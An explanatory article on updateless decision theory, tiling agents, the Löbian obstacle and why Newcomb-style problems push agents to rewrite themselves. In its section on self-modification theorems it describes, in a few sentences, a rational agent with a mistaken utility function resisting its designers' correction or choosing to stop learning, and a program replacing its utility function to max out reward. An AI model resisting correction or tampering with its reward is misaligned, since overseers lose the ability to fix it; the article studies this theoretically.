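# Updateless decision theory and self-modification through a decision procedure chosen in advance

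## Self-modification, trust in a successor and the Vingean principle

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. An agent following UDT takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. Programs get most of the attention because they can rewrite their own decision procedures, which people can do only clumsily. Whether a program would choose to do this depends on the decision theory it starts with and on how far it trusts the program it would become.

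### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Decision theorists describe an agent's beliefs with probabilities and its goals with a utility, which is a number for how good each outcome is. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

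This does not specify which probabilities belong in the sum. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome conditional on the agent's taking the action, so it treats the action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the action causes and holds fixed everything the action cannot influence. The two theories give the same answer for most everyday choices.

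They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all of this, and nobody can now change what the boxes contain.

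Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100 whichever way the agent chooses, and that utility is measured in dollars. For an EDT agent, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the expected value of that choice is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and would do so at any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

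A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change a prediction that has already been made. If it assigns probability *q* to the million being in the box, then taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the agent takes both and almost always gets $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor simply rewards people who choose badly, and philosophers still disagree about who is right.

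For self-modification, that argument matters less than a fact both camps can accept. A CDT agent that sees Newcomb's problem coming, and can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, has a good causal reason to turn itself into an agent that takes one box, because the rewrite would cause the million to be there. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, count this against CDT because they consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. They concede that requiring a theory not to recommend such a switch is a strict condition. One might also reject the condition, since a person who accepts a large fee to become a worse reasoner has not shown that the old reasoning was faulty. But it is hard to ignore for anyone who wants to know what a self-modifying program will look like after a year of modifying itself, because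 a program that fails the condition will not keep the decision theory its designers gave it.

### A changed self as a successor

For the purposes of decision theory, rewriting one's own code and building a second machine are the same, because in both cases an agent chooses now what kind of agent will choose later. The later agent, called the successor, may be a rewritten version of the first agent, a separate machine, or the first agent at a later time with its code unchanged, since leaving oneself alone is also a choice of successor. Demski, describing his research project in *seeking collaborators*, pairs the successor with a "predecessor" and notes that researchers usually imagine the two as the same agent at different times.

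Demski and colleagues turn this into a definition of trust. Their basic unit is the agent at a single moment of decision, and they treat what we would ordinarily call one agent as a collection of such moments. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify it, the earlier moment does not prefer to. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available, and it does not involve feelings or even honesty. A program that can choose only between its present code and a blank disk will "trust" its present code, but we learn very little about the code from that.

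Trust that carries on down a line of successors is usually called tiling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the term in their 2013 paper on tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle. The abstract, which Yudkowsky posted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. An agent design therefore tiles if an agent built to it does not prefer a successor with a different design.

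A single desirable property rarely tiles by itself. Suppose a program has a rule against deleting its own activity log. Whether it keeps that rule when it can edit its code depends on what it wants, how much it thinks the log hinders it, and how it weighs the two. An argument that the rule survives must rely on these other features, and it fails if the program might edit those too, so Demski and colleagues look for whole designs that tile.

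Their definition also covers two different agents, not just one agent at two times. A person deciding whether to switch on an AI system is in the position of the earlier agent. The roles can also be reversed. An AI system trusts people in the same technical sense if it has no wish to interfere when they try to correct it or shut it down. The authors expect no practical advice on such cases soon. Their results concern idealised agents, which they regard as the easiest place to begin.

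### The Löbian obstacle

The early work on tiling concerned agents that act only on proof, although no person or program makes all its decisions that way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from MIRI, explain the choice by analogy with autopilot software. Engineers often use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, and an agent about to make a dangerous change to itself might sensibly hold the change to the same standard.

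Suppose an agent performs an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action achieves its goal, and it considers building a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. The agent does not know what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will first have proved that its action achieves the goal. To approve the plan, the agent must prove from its own axioms that, for every action the successor might find, if those axioms prove that the action achieves the goal, then it really does. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that if a system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves "if this statement has a proof in the system, then it is true", the system also proves the statement itself. An agent that could prove this conditional for every possible action could therefore prove that every action achieves its goal, including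 actions that would wreck it, and its proofs would be worthless. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent whose proofs are worth having can prove the conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, which does not help with actions it has not thought of.

The special case where the statement is a contradiction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Even if the agent's axioms are sound and its designers have good reason to think so, the agent cannot argue "my successor reasons as I do, and I reason soundly, so it reasons soundly", though a person in its place would find this argument natural.

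In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, Weaver (2013) distinguishes a licence to perform one action from a general permission to delegate. The licence requires the agent to accept a single judgement, while delegating requires it to affirm in advance that any judgement the second agent might ever make is correct.

The agent could get around this obstacle by building a successor with weaker axioms, whose soundness its own axioms can prove. But the successor must do the same in turn, so each generation can prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found constructions that avoid this decline. Weaver describes two of them, each an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can give a provable justification for activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. He calls them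 clever, though with "a nonstandard flavor", and offers his own solution, which relies on what an agent may rightly assert. The obstacle therefore rules out the obvious argument by which a self-improving agent would come to trust what it builds, but it does not rule out such agents.

The difficulty remains. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes this line of work as a search for conditions under which an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or conservative. An agent becomes inconsistent if it trusts all of its own proofs, and it is conservative if it stays consistent by refusing to build anything as capable as itself.

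The obstacle also affects agents that don't do arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three assumptions shared by standard logics of knowledge and belief: the agent believes what follows from its beliefs by a simple inference, it believes that it believes what it does, and it believes whatever the logic itself proves. If the logic also allows sentences that refer to the agent's own beliefs, Löb's theorem follows. Many of these logics also assume that what an agent knows is true, or at least that an agent never believes a contradiction. Either assumption, combined with Löb's theorem, makes the logic inconsistent. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and it proposes two replacements. This should not be a problem for game theory models whose players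 can't form self-referring sentences, but it is a reason not to use those models unaltered for a program that examines its own code.

An agent that acts on proof is also limited in that it acts once it has proved that an action reaches the goal, without checking whether another action would do better. Economists call such an agent a satisficer because it accepts any option that clears a threshold. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that the results on trusting a more capable future self cover only limited decision procedures of this sort. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a different basis for trust, and one might hope that it is less demanding. The agent only has to expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, rather than prove that every action the successor takes is good, and this expectation can hold even if the successor makes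 occasional mistakes.

Stuart Armstrong gave this hope some support in 2013. According to Demski and colleagues, he pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so agents who reason with probabilities do not meet the obstacle in its original form. He did not show that any such agent tiles. It is also unclear how much of the difficulty he removed, since Soares and Fallenstein wrote a year later that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics "in a straightforward way". The two claims can both be true, because a probabilistic agent may escape Löb's theorem and still get into difficulties when it assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Whether it does depends on the particular system of probabilities.

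### Trusting a player whose moves one cannot predict

These problems all arise because the agent wants a general guarantee. An obvious suggestion is for the agent to list the successor's actions and check each one instead. If it could do this, Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle, because the agent would be proving ordinary statements about particular actions.

Chess is the usual example of why an agent cannot predict exactly what a smarter successor will do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played far better than the people who programmed it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Its programmers could not do this. Even so, they had good grounds for believing that it would try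 to win, and that it would succeed against most opponents, because they knew how it selected its moves.

A chess player is in the same position when deciding whether to think for another minute. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* notes that the player would not do so if it expected the extra thinking to be aimed at losing. But it cannot know in advance what it will think, or it would not need the extra minute.

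Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the point after Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who stressed how hard it is for people to foresee what a more intelligent being would do. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in all scenarios, it would already know what to do in all of them, and the successor would be no smarter. The Vingean principle therefore requires a tiling result to allow for successors whose particular choices the earlier agent cannot predict. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the earlier agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, what state it will be in, or what it will do. It can use only general statements of the form "whatever the successor observes and whatever it then does, such-and-such will hold". Löb's theorem prevents the proof-based agent from proving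 these statements, and the principle rules out the one easy way around that obstacle, which is to check the successor's particular choices in advance.

Under the Vingean principle, a successor need only be unpredictable in some of the situations that matter. A beginner can often predict a grandmaster's next move, for instance when there is a free queen to take, without being a grandmaster. How many situations are unpredictable depends on the job. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. The general has far more room to come up with something nobody had considered.

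A reader commenting on the Arbital entry reasonably asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations by hand. In principle they could, but they would be running Deep Blue very slowly. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who examined one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and would find the right move long after the game was over.

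Deep Blue's programmers had its code and could see the board, so their doubt about its moves came only from not having carried out the computation. This is computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. Much of the literature calls it logical uncertainty, but Demski and colleagues prefer the newer term. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box that has one chute at the top and two below. A ball goes in at the top, passes through a very complicated machine, and drops out of one of the lower chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is in the box is uncertain in the ordinary way, but even someone who has the full blueprint may not know where the ball will come out, because working it out is too laborious.

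Standard probability theory cannot describe someone who knows a chess program's code but can't predict its moves. It assumes that every reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning that they know everything that follows from the facts they know. Given Deep Blue's code and the position on the board, such a reasoner would assign probability 1 to the right move. Nothing the program did could surprise them, and they would have no use for it. Game theory makes the same assumption. To solve a game by backward induction, a game theorist computes what the last player would do and works back to the first move. If the last player is a smarter successor, the earlier agent has to do all of the successor's thinking for it.

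Expected utility maximisation, in its usual form, falls short as a theory of self-modification. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI paper, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. They judged in the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that the framework of expected utility maximisation fails to reflect the Vingean principle, and for that reason they turned to proof-based agents. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but a proof can establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing them, and they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. At that point, there was no satisfactory theory of agents that weigh probabilities and also face successors they cannot predict.

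Under UDT, an agent instead uses its prior to choose a complete policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might ever make. Its later selves only look up what they have observed and do what the rule prescribes. Since the earlier agent chose the rule, it has no reason to want them to do anything else. Neither Löb's theorem nor the quality of the successor's judgement seems to matter here. A chess player with such a policy would have a table of the best reply to every position and would never need to think during a game. Nobody has such a table for chess, but if an agent could settle every later choice in advance, it is unclear whether there would be anything left for it to trust.

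## How updateless decision theory selects a policy

To compare policies, an updateless agent needs a utility function *u* and a prior *p*. It also needs to know the set of observations it might make and the set of actions available after each observation *o*, which Demski and colleagues write as *O* and *A*ₒ. An observation includes all the information the agent has at that moment, including its memories, so two situations the agent can't tell apart count as one observation. A policy π assigns one available action to each observation.

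The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. An agent with ten possible observations and two actions for each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and with thirty observations it has more than a billion.

### One response at a time

Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, does not compare whole policies. He described it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, before the theory had its current name. He wrote that he was combining ideas from the forum because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his own "timeless decision theory" soon.

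Dai's agent is a program with access to its own source code, *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output *Y*. The world is also a program, and it runs *S* as a subroutine. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, then every part of the world program that calls *S* with that input gets *Y* back, including the agent's own body and any predictor that runs a copy of the agent's code. The agent works out how the world would run under each possible output and returns the output with the highest expected utility. If it is unsure which program describes its world, it considers several and weights each by its probability.

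Demski and colleagues write this as a formula:

π\*(*o*) = argmax over *a* in *A*ₒ of E*ₚ*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

Here π\* is the policy the agent actually follows, and "argmax" means the action that maximizes the expression after it. That expression is the expected utility under the prior, on the supposition to the right of the bar. The supposition amounts to "when I observe *o*, I do *a*".

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that UDT 1.0 differs from evidential decision theory (EDT) in only one respect. An EDT agent supposes both that it takes the action and that it has made the observation *o*. UDT 1.0 leaves out the second supposition. The agent still considers what it would do on seeing *o*, but it averages the results over all the worlds its prior allows, including those in which it never sees *o*.

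### Counterfactual mugging

The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, a few months before Dai's theory. Demski and colleagues restate it with smaller sums. Omega, a being that can predict the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing if not. The agent knows all of this.

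Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, because it costs $10 half the time and brings in $100 half the time. A policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. An updateful agent evaluates its options using probabilities revised by what it has observed, so it gives tails a probability of zero. Paying is worth −$10 to it and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. Agents following EDT or causal decision theory (CDT) do the same. A UDT agent also sees that the coin landed heads, but it still gives each side a probability of one half when it compares its options. The policy of paying after heads then has an expected value of $45, so it pays.

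According to LessWrong, a CDT or EDT agent may have an ordinary reason to pay if Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent. The copy also sees heads and hears the request, so an agent that thinks it might be the copy may pay because its answer could earn the original $100. Paying looks like a pure loss only to an agent that is sure it is not the copy.

In the original version, from *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega asks for $100 after tails and offers $10,000 after heads, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Nesov also stipulated that the agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed. An agent that knew earlier could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay, which would make refusing the worse option. Since Nesov's agent has no chance to do this, only its way of making decisions can lead it to pay.

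Nesov asked his readers whether paying was an example of winning, and they disagreed. One argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the request comes. Another replied that the coin had already landed on the losing side, so paying now could not make the $10,000 any more likely. Neither made an arithmetic mistake, but they disagreed about which probabilities should guide the choice. Calculating expected utilities cannot settle that disagreement, because the calculation requires choosing the probabilities first.

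A third reader offered a more familiar case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and your neighbour Bob spends $100 on one for you while you are out. The ticket loses, and Bob asks for his money back. Many people would pay him. But another reader pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob and may want favours from him, whereas you will never see Omega again. Intuitions about whether to pay Bob are therefore weak evidence about whether to pay Omega.

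Whether UDT recommends paying depends on the agent's prior. Nesov's readers invented No-mega, which gives money only to agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega offers $100 and the agent's prior assigns probability *r* to meeting No-mega instead of Omega. The policy of paying is then worth (1 − *r*) × $45 and the policy of refusing is worth *r* × $100, so paying is better only if *r* is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. One reader objected that a being like No-mega could cancel out the reason for any commitment. But this is a problem only for an agent that thinks such beings are about as likely as Omega. In Nesov's problem, the agent has met Omega and has no particular reason to expect No-mega.

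A UDT agent can respond to evidence, because its policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. In many problems, the best policy is the one an updateful agent would follow. Dai illustrated this with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with red. Four-ninths of those orders continue with another red, so an answer of 4/9 gives the best average score across them. An agent that updated by Bayes' rule would also say 4/9.

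In counterfactual mugging, what the agent does after heads also affects what it receives after tails. An updateful agent ignores this effect because it has ruled out tails, so it chooses differently from an updateless agent.

### From single responses to a whole policy

UDT 1.0 can fail when the payoff depends on several responses together. Dai had assumed that choosing the best response to each observation would produce the best overall policy, but in 2010 he found that it might not.

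Demski and colleagues use two buttons to illustrate the problem. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It remembers these rules throughout.

The agent knows which turn it is on, so the two turns are different observations, and UDT 1.0 chooses a response to each separately. Let *q* be the probability, according to the agent's prior, that it presses green on the other turn. Suppose for simplicity that *q* is the same whichever button the agent is considering now. Pressing green is worth $10 × *q* and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − *q*), so green is better only if *q* is greater than 1/3. If *q* is 1/4, green is worth $2.50 and red is worth $3.75. The agent therefore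 presses red on both turns, as it had thought likely, and gets $5 when it could have had $10.

The agent would do better if it were certain that its two responses would match. It would then treat pressing green now as pressing green both times, so it would compare $10 with $5 and choose green. The experimenter could also solve the problem by not telling the agent which turn it is on. The agent would then have only one possible observation and one response to choose, and UDT 1.0 would press green every time.

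Dai's own example is harder to escape in this way. Two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each has to choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. If the agent believes that the copies always choose alike, both options look worthless. If it believes that they always choose differently, both look worth $10. The options tie under either belief, so both copies take whichever comes first on their list and get nothing.

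Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, is to choose the whole policy in a single maximisation:

π\* = argmax over π in Π of E*ₚ*(*u* | π\* = π)

The agent finds the policy in Π, the set of all policies, with the highest expected utility under the prior, then looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. The two-button case has four policies. Pressing green on both turns is worth $10, pressing red on both turns is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. Each policy already specifies what the agent does on the other turn, so its expected utility does not depend on *q*, and the agent chooses green on both turns whatever its prior implies about its own habits.

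In Dai's example, two policies tie at $10. One assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2, and the other does the reverse. Since both copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy, which gives them different actions. Two agents with the same goals but different code might break the tie differently and get nothing, and UDT 1.1 alone does not solve that problem.

In a variant posted on LessWrong, the other choice is only simulated. The experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates the agent's choice for the opposite result, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. By the same calculation as before, UDT 1.0 takes the $20 only if it assigns a probability above 1/3 to choosing $20 after the other result, while UDT 1.1 always takes the $20.

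### Plans made beforehand in game theory

Economists usually require a plan to be subgame perfect, meaning that the player would still want to carry it out at every later point, including points that the plan itself makes unlikely. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Bob believes her, he does not steal and she never has to act. But once he has stolen something, carrying out the threat would only leave her worse off, so subgame perfection rules it out.

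UDT drops the requirement. Suppose that a theft costs Alice $50 and that carrying out her threat costs her another $200. Suppose Bob steals 90 per cent of the time from people who let thefts go and 1 per cent of the time from people who retaliate. Letting thefts go has an expected cost of 0.9 × $50 = $45, while retaliating has an expected cost of 0.01 × $250 = $2.50, so a UDT agent in Alice's position would retaliate. As with Omega, the recommendation depends on the prior. If Bob stole from retaliators 20 per cent of the time, retaliating would have an expected cost of $50 and the agent would let the theft go.

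In standard single-player decision problems, the plan that is best *ex ante*, before the relevant observations arrive, is usually still best after they arrive, provided the player remembers what they have seen and done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) showed that this can fail for a player who forgets.

In their example, a driver sits in a bar late at night and plans his journey home. The highway has two exits that look the same to him, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). He cannot plan to leave at the second exit, because he will not know when he is there. He can plan only to take any exit he reaches, which gives him 0, or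 always to continue, which gives him 1, so he plans to continue.

When he reaches an intersection, he remembers this plan and concludes that he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now appears to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 he gets by continuing. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an intersection. But if he acts on this reason whenever it arises, he will leave at the first exit and get nothing.

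The conflict remains even if the driver can randomise. If he continues with probability *x* at each intersection, he gets home with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and reaches the motel with probability *x*². His expected payoff is 4*x*(1 − *x*) + *x*² = 4*x* − 3*x*², which is highest at *x* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to exit with probability 1/3 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

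On this plan, he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. When he finds himself at an intersection, it seems natural to assign a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he uses this belief to recalculate his best plan, assuming he will also follow the new plan at any later intersection. Exiting with probability 2/3 then appears to be worth 1.8, and his original plan only 1.6. Judged from the bar, however, the new plan is worth 1 and the original 4/3. The only plan he would not want to revise on the way is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar.

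Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this creates a paradox or any inconsistency. They argue that at an intersection he can decide only what he does there, and must take his behaviour at the other intersection as given. If he expects to exit with probability 1/3 at the other one, then exiting now and continuing now both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his original plan.

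Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that the driver should follow the best advance plan, which they called "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they saw no compelling reason to rule out a driver who considers changing his later actions as well as his current one. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they imagined that the driver consults a program at each intersection. After the program gives its answer, he can type "Y" to carry it out, or "N" to erase the program and install another that continues with some fixed probability. Suppose the program recommends the best advance plan and the replacement continues with probability 1/3. By the calculation above, the replacement appears to be worth 1.8 and the existing program 1.6, so a driver who trusts his revised probabilities will erase the better program.

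A UDT agent would keep the program. It makes only one observation, that it is at an intersection, so its policy has a single entry. If "exit with probability 1/3" counts as one of its actions, both versions of UDT choose it, and neither needs a belief about which intersection the agent has reached. Dai introduced the example to LessWrong in September 2009, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The example resembles Newcomb's problem in that the agent's choice is linked to something else that affects the outcome. According to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, the link here comes from the driver's poor memory, so the example needs no predictor.

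The advance plan looks less strange on an older interpretation of such problems, which Piccione and Rubinstein credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. On this interpretation, the decision maker is an organisation whose many members share a goal but act at different times, and their instructions have to be simple. If head office can send only one instruction to everybody, it should choose the one that does best overall. An employee who receives it might reasonably wonder which position they are in, but the organisation does worse if every employee acts on their own guess.

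### Self-reference and choices of probability zero

Both UDT formulas define π\* with an expression that contains π\*. This looks circular, because the agent seems to need to know its policy before it can choose one. It cannot learn its policy by running its own code, since the code would have to run itself again, without end.

Demski and colleagues note that quines resolve the circularity. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. It stores the text of its main instructions and uses that text twice, once as data to print and once to reconstruct the part of the program that does the printing. With the same technique, an agent's code can include a full description of itself. The agent can then consider the supposition "the program with this description returns *a* when it observes *o*" before it knows what the program returns. If it already knew,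 the supposition would be either trivially true or a contradiction.

A quine lets the agent refer to itself, but the agent needs something else to work out what to expect if the supposition is true. Dai assumed the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this, and listed the treatment of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. LessWrong still describes a robust theory of such uncertainty as essential to a full statement of UDT.

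Another difficulty is that an agent cannot calculate a conditional expected utility for an option it is certain it won't take. The expected utility given a supposition is the sum of the utilities of the outcomes in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities, divided by the probability of the supposition. If that probability is zero, the calculation divides zero by zero. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging understands its own code so well that it is certain it will pay. Refusing then has no defined expected utility, so the agent cannot compare it with the $45 for paying.

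Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) met the same difficulty in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a study of agents that act over many steps. They found two natural ways to extend EDT to such agents, conditioning on either the agent's next action or its entire policy. For both, they require the agent's model of the world to give every available action a positive probability in every possible situation, even though their agents follow deterministic policies. They accept this mismatch between the model and reality, and assume that the model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent.

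This makes the expected utilities defined but does not guarantee that they are sensible. Suppose the agent thinks it would refuse to pay only if its hardware failed. It then calculates the expected utility of refusing with broken hardware, which may be far lower than that of refusing with working hardware. The agent could reject a good option because it associates the option with a fault.

The requirement is also harder to meet for whole policies than for single actions. If an agent gives each unlikely action a probability of 1 per cent, independently for each of ten observations, then the policy of taking all ten unlikely actions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. With infinitely many observations, even a policy made up entirely of likely actions can have a probability of zero, because multiplying 0.99 repeatedly by itself gives a product that approaches zero. Demski and colleagues prefer UDT 1.0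 partly because it avoids conditioning on infinite policies. A UDT 1.0 agent supposes only one response at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate its responses, as in the two-button case.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. Like UDT, it evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure and judges patterns of behaviour by how well they serve the agent. *On Functional Decision Theory* disputes that standard. FDT uses a causal graph to work out what would follow from each output. According to a remark by Soares quoted on LessWrong, Dai hopes to do this instead by conditioning on the output under uncertainty about logical facts.

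## Why Newcomb-style problems make agents want to modify themselves

An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a good reason not to modify itself. A successor with different goals, or a worse way of pursuing the same ones, would achieve less of what the agent wants now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this reasoning as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. The theorem depends on an assumption that fails when somebody can read the agent's code and predict what it will do.

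### Agents that nobody is predicting

In this model, the agent acts at each step and then receives a percept, an observation from the environment. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have from the next step on, with the option of keeping its current one. The agent can make any change at any step, which is more than a real program could do. But if an agent declines every harmful change when all of them are available, a weaker agent of the same kind will decline the few it can make.

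Whether an agent wants to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, so the highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The agent can reach this total by adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. For example, a chess program that types its moves into a text interface might find a bug that lets it replace its utility function with this one. It would then have no reason to play good chess.

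An "ignorant" agent evaluates the future with its present utility function, but predicts the future as though its present policy will keep making the choices even after it installs a different one. It therefore expects self-modification to change nothing, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and might install a ruinous policy by accident.

A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that the policy it installs will make its later choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are equally good by the original utility function. Suppose a candidate policy would do worse than the original after one percept and no better after any other. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the candidate has a lower expected utility. If the percept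 has a 10 per cent probability and the loss would be 0.2, expected utility falls by 0.02, before any discount for delay. The agent rejects the candidate, and the same argument applies at the next step. A new policy may still contain bad instructions for situations the agent will never reach.

Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent, which is more reassuring for a designer. But if the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, and if they built the agent to learn its utility function over time, it may prefer to stop learning.

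The theorem assumes that the agent's self-modifications affect its percepts only through its later actions. This is reasonable for a chess program whose opponent sees only its moves, but false if the opponent has read the program's code and prepared for its future moves. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's policy before the agent acts. An agent can therefore meet all the other conditions of the theorem and still want a new policy, because the new policy would change what it finds in the box.

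### Two predictors and a rewrite at 10:00

Suppose a CDT agent will play Newcomb's problem twice at noon, with a different predictor and pair of boxes each time. The boxes hold the usual sums, and both predictors are always right. The first predictor scans the agent's code at 9:00 and fills her boxes immediately. The agent can rewrite itself only once, at 10:00. The second predictor scans the agent at 11:00 and fills her boxes then. The agent knows this timetable, and the first predictor accounts for the coming rewrite in her forecast.

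At 10:00, the agent chooses how its successor will play both games. A rewrite can no longer causally affect the first pair of boxes, so the agent assigns a fixed probability *q* to the million being there. But a rewrite will cause the second predictor to put in the million or leave it out. The agent therefore calculates its successor's expected winnings as follows.

| Successor's choices | First game | Second game |
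|---|---|---|
| One box in both games | *q* × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, then one box | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box, then both boxes | *q* × $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes in both games | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

The second row is best whatever *q* is, so the CDT agent writes a successor that takes both boxes in the first game and one box in the second, rather than keeping CDT or becoming a UDT agent. The first predictor foresaw this at 9:00 and left her opaque box empty, so the successor wins $1,000 in the first game and $1,000,000 in the second. If the agent had kept CDT, it would have won $2,000 in all, while an agent that had followed UDT since before 9:00 would have won $2,000,000.

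If writing the exception for the first game cost more than $1,000, the agent would leave it out and take one box both times. The first predictor would have foreseen that too, and the agent would end up with $2,000,000.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the successor as an agent that treats the moment of its creation as special, taking one box if the predictor examined the successor's code but both boxes if she examined the code of the CDT agent that wrote it. Any agents the successor builds will keep the same cut-off. It judges everything by what the CDT agent could still cause at 10:00, and because that standard stays fixed, it has no reason to rewrite itself again at one o'clock. The design is stable even though it gave up $999,000 in the first game. Demski and colleagues study tiling because designers want a system's good properties to last, but the same stability can preserve a flaw.

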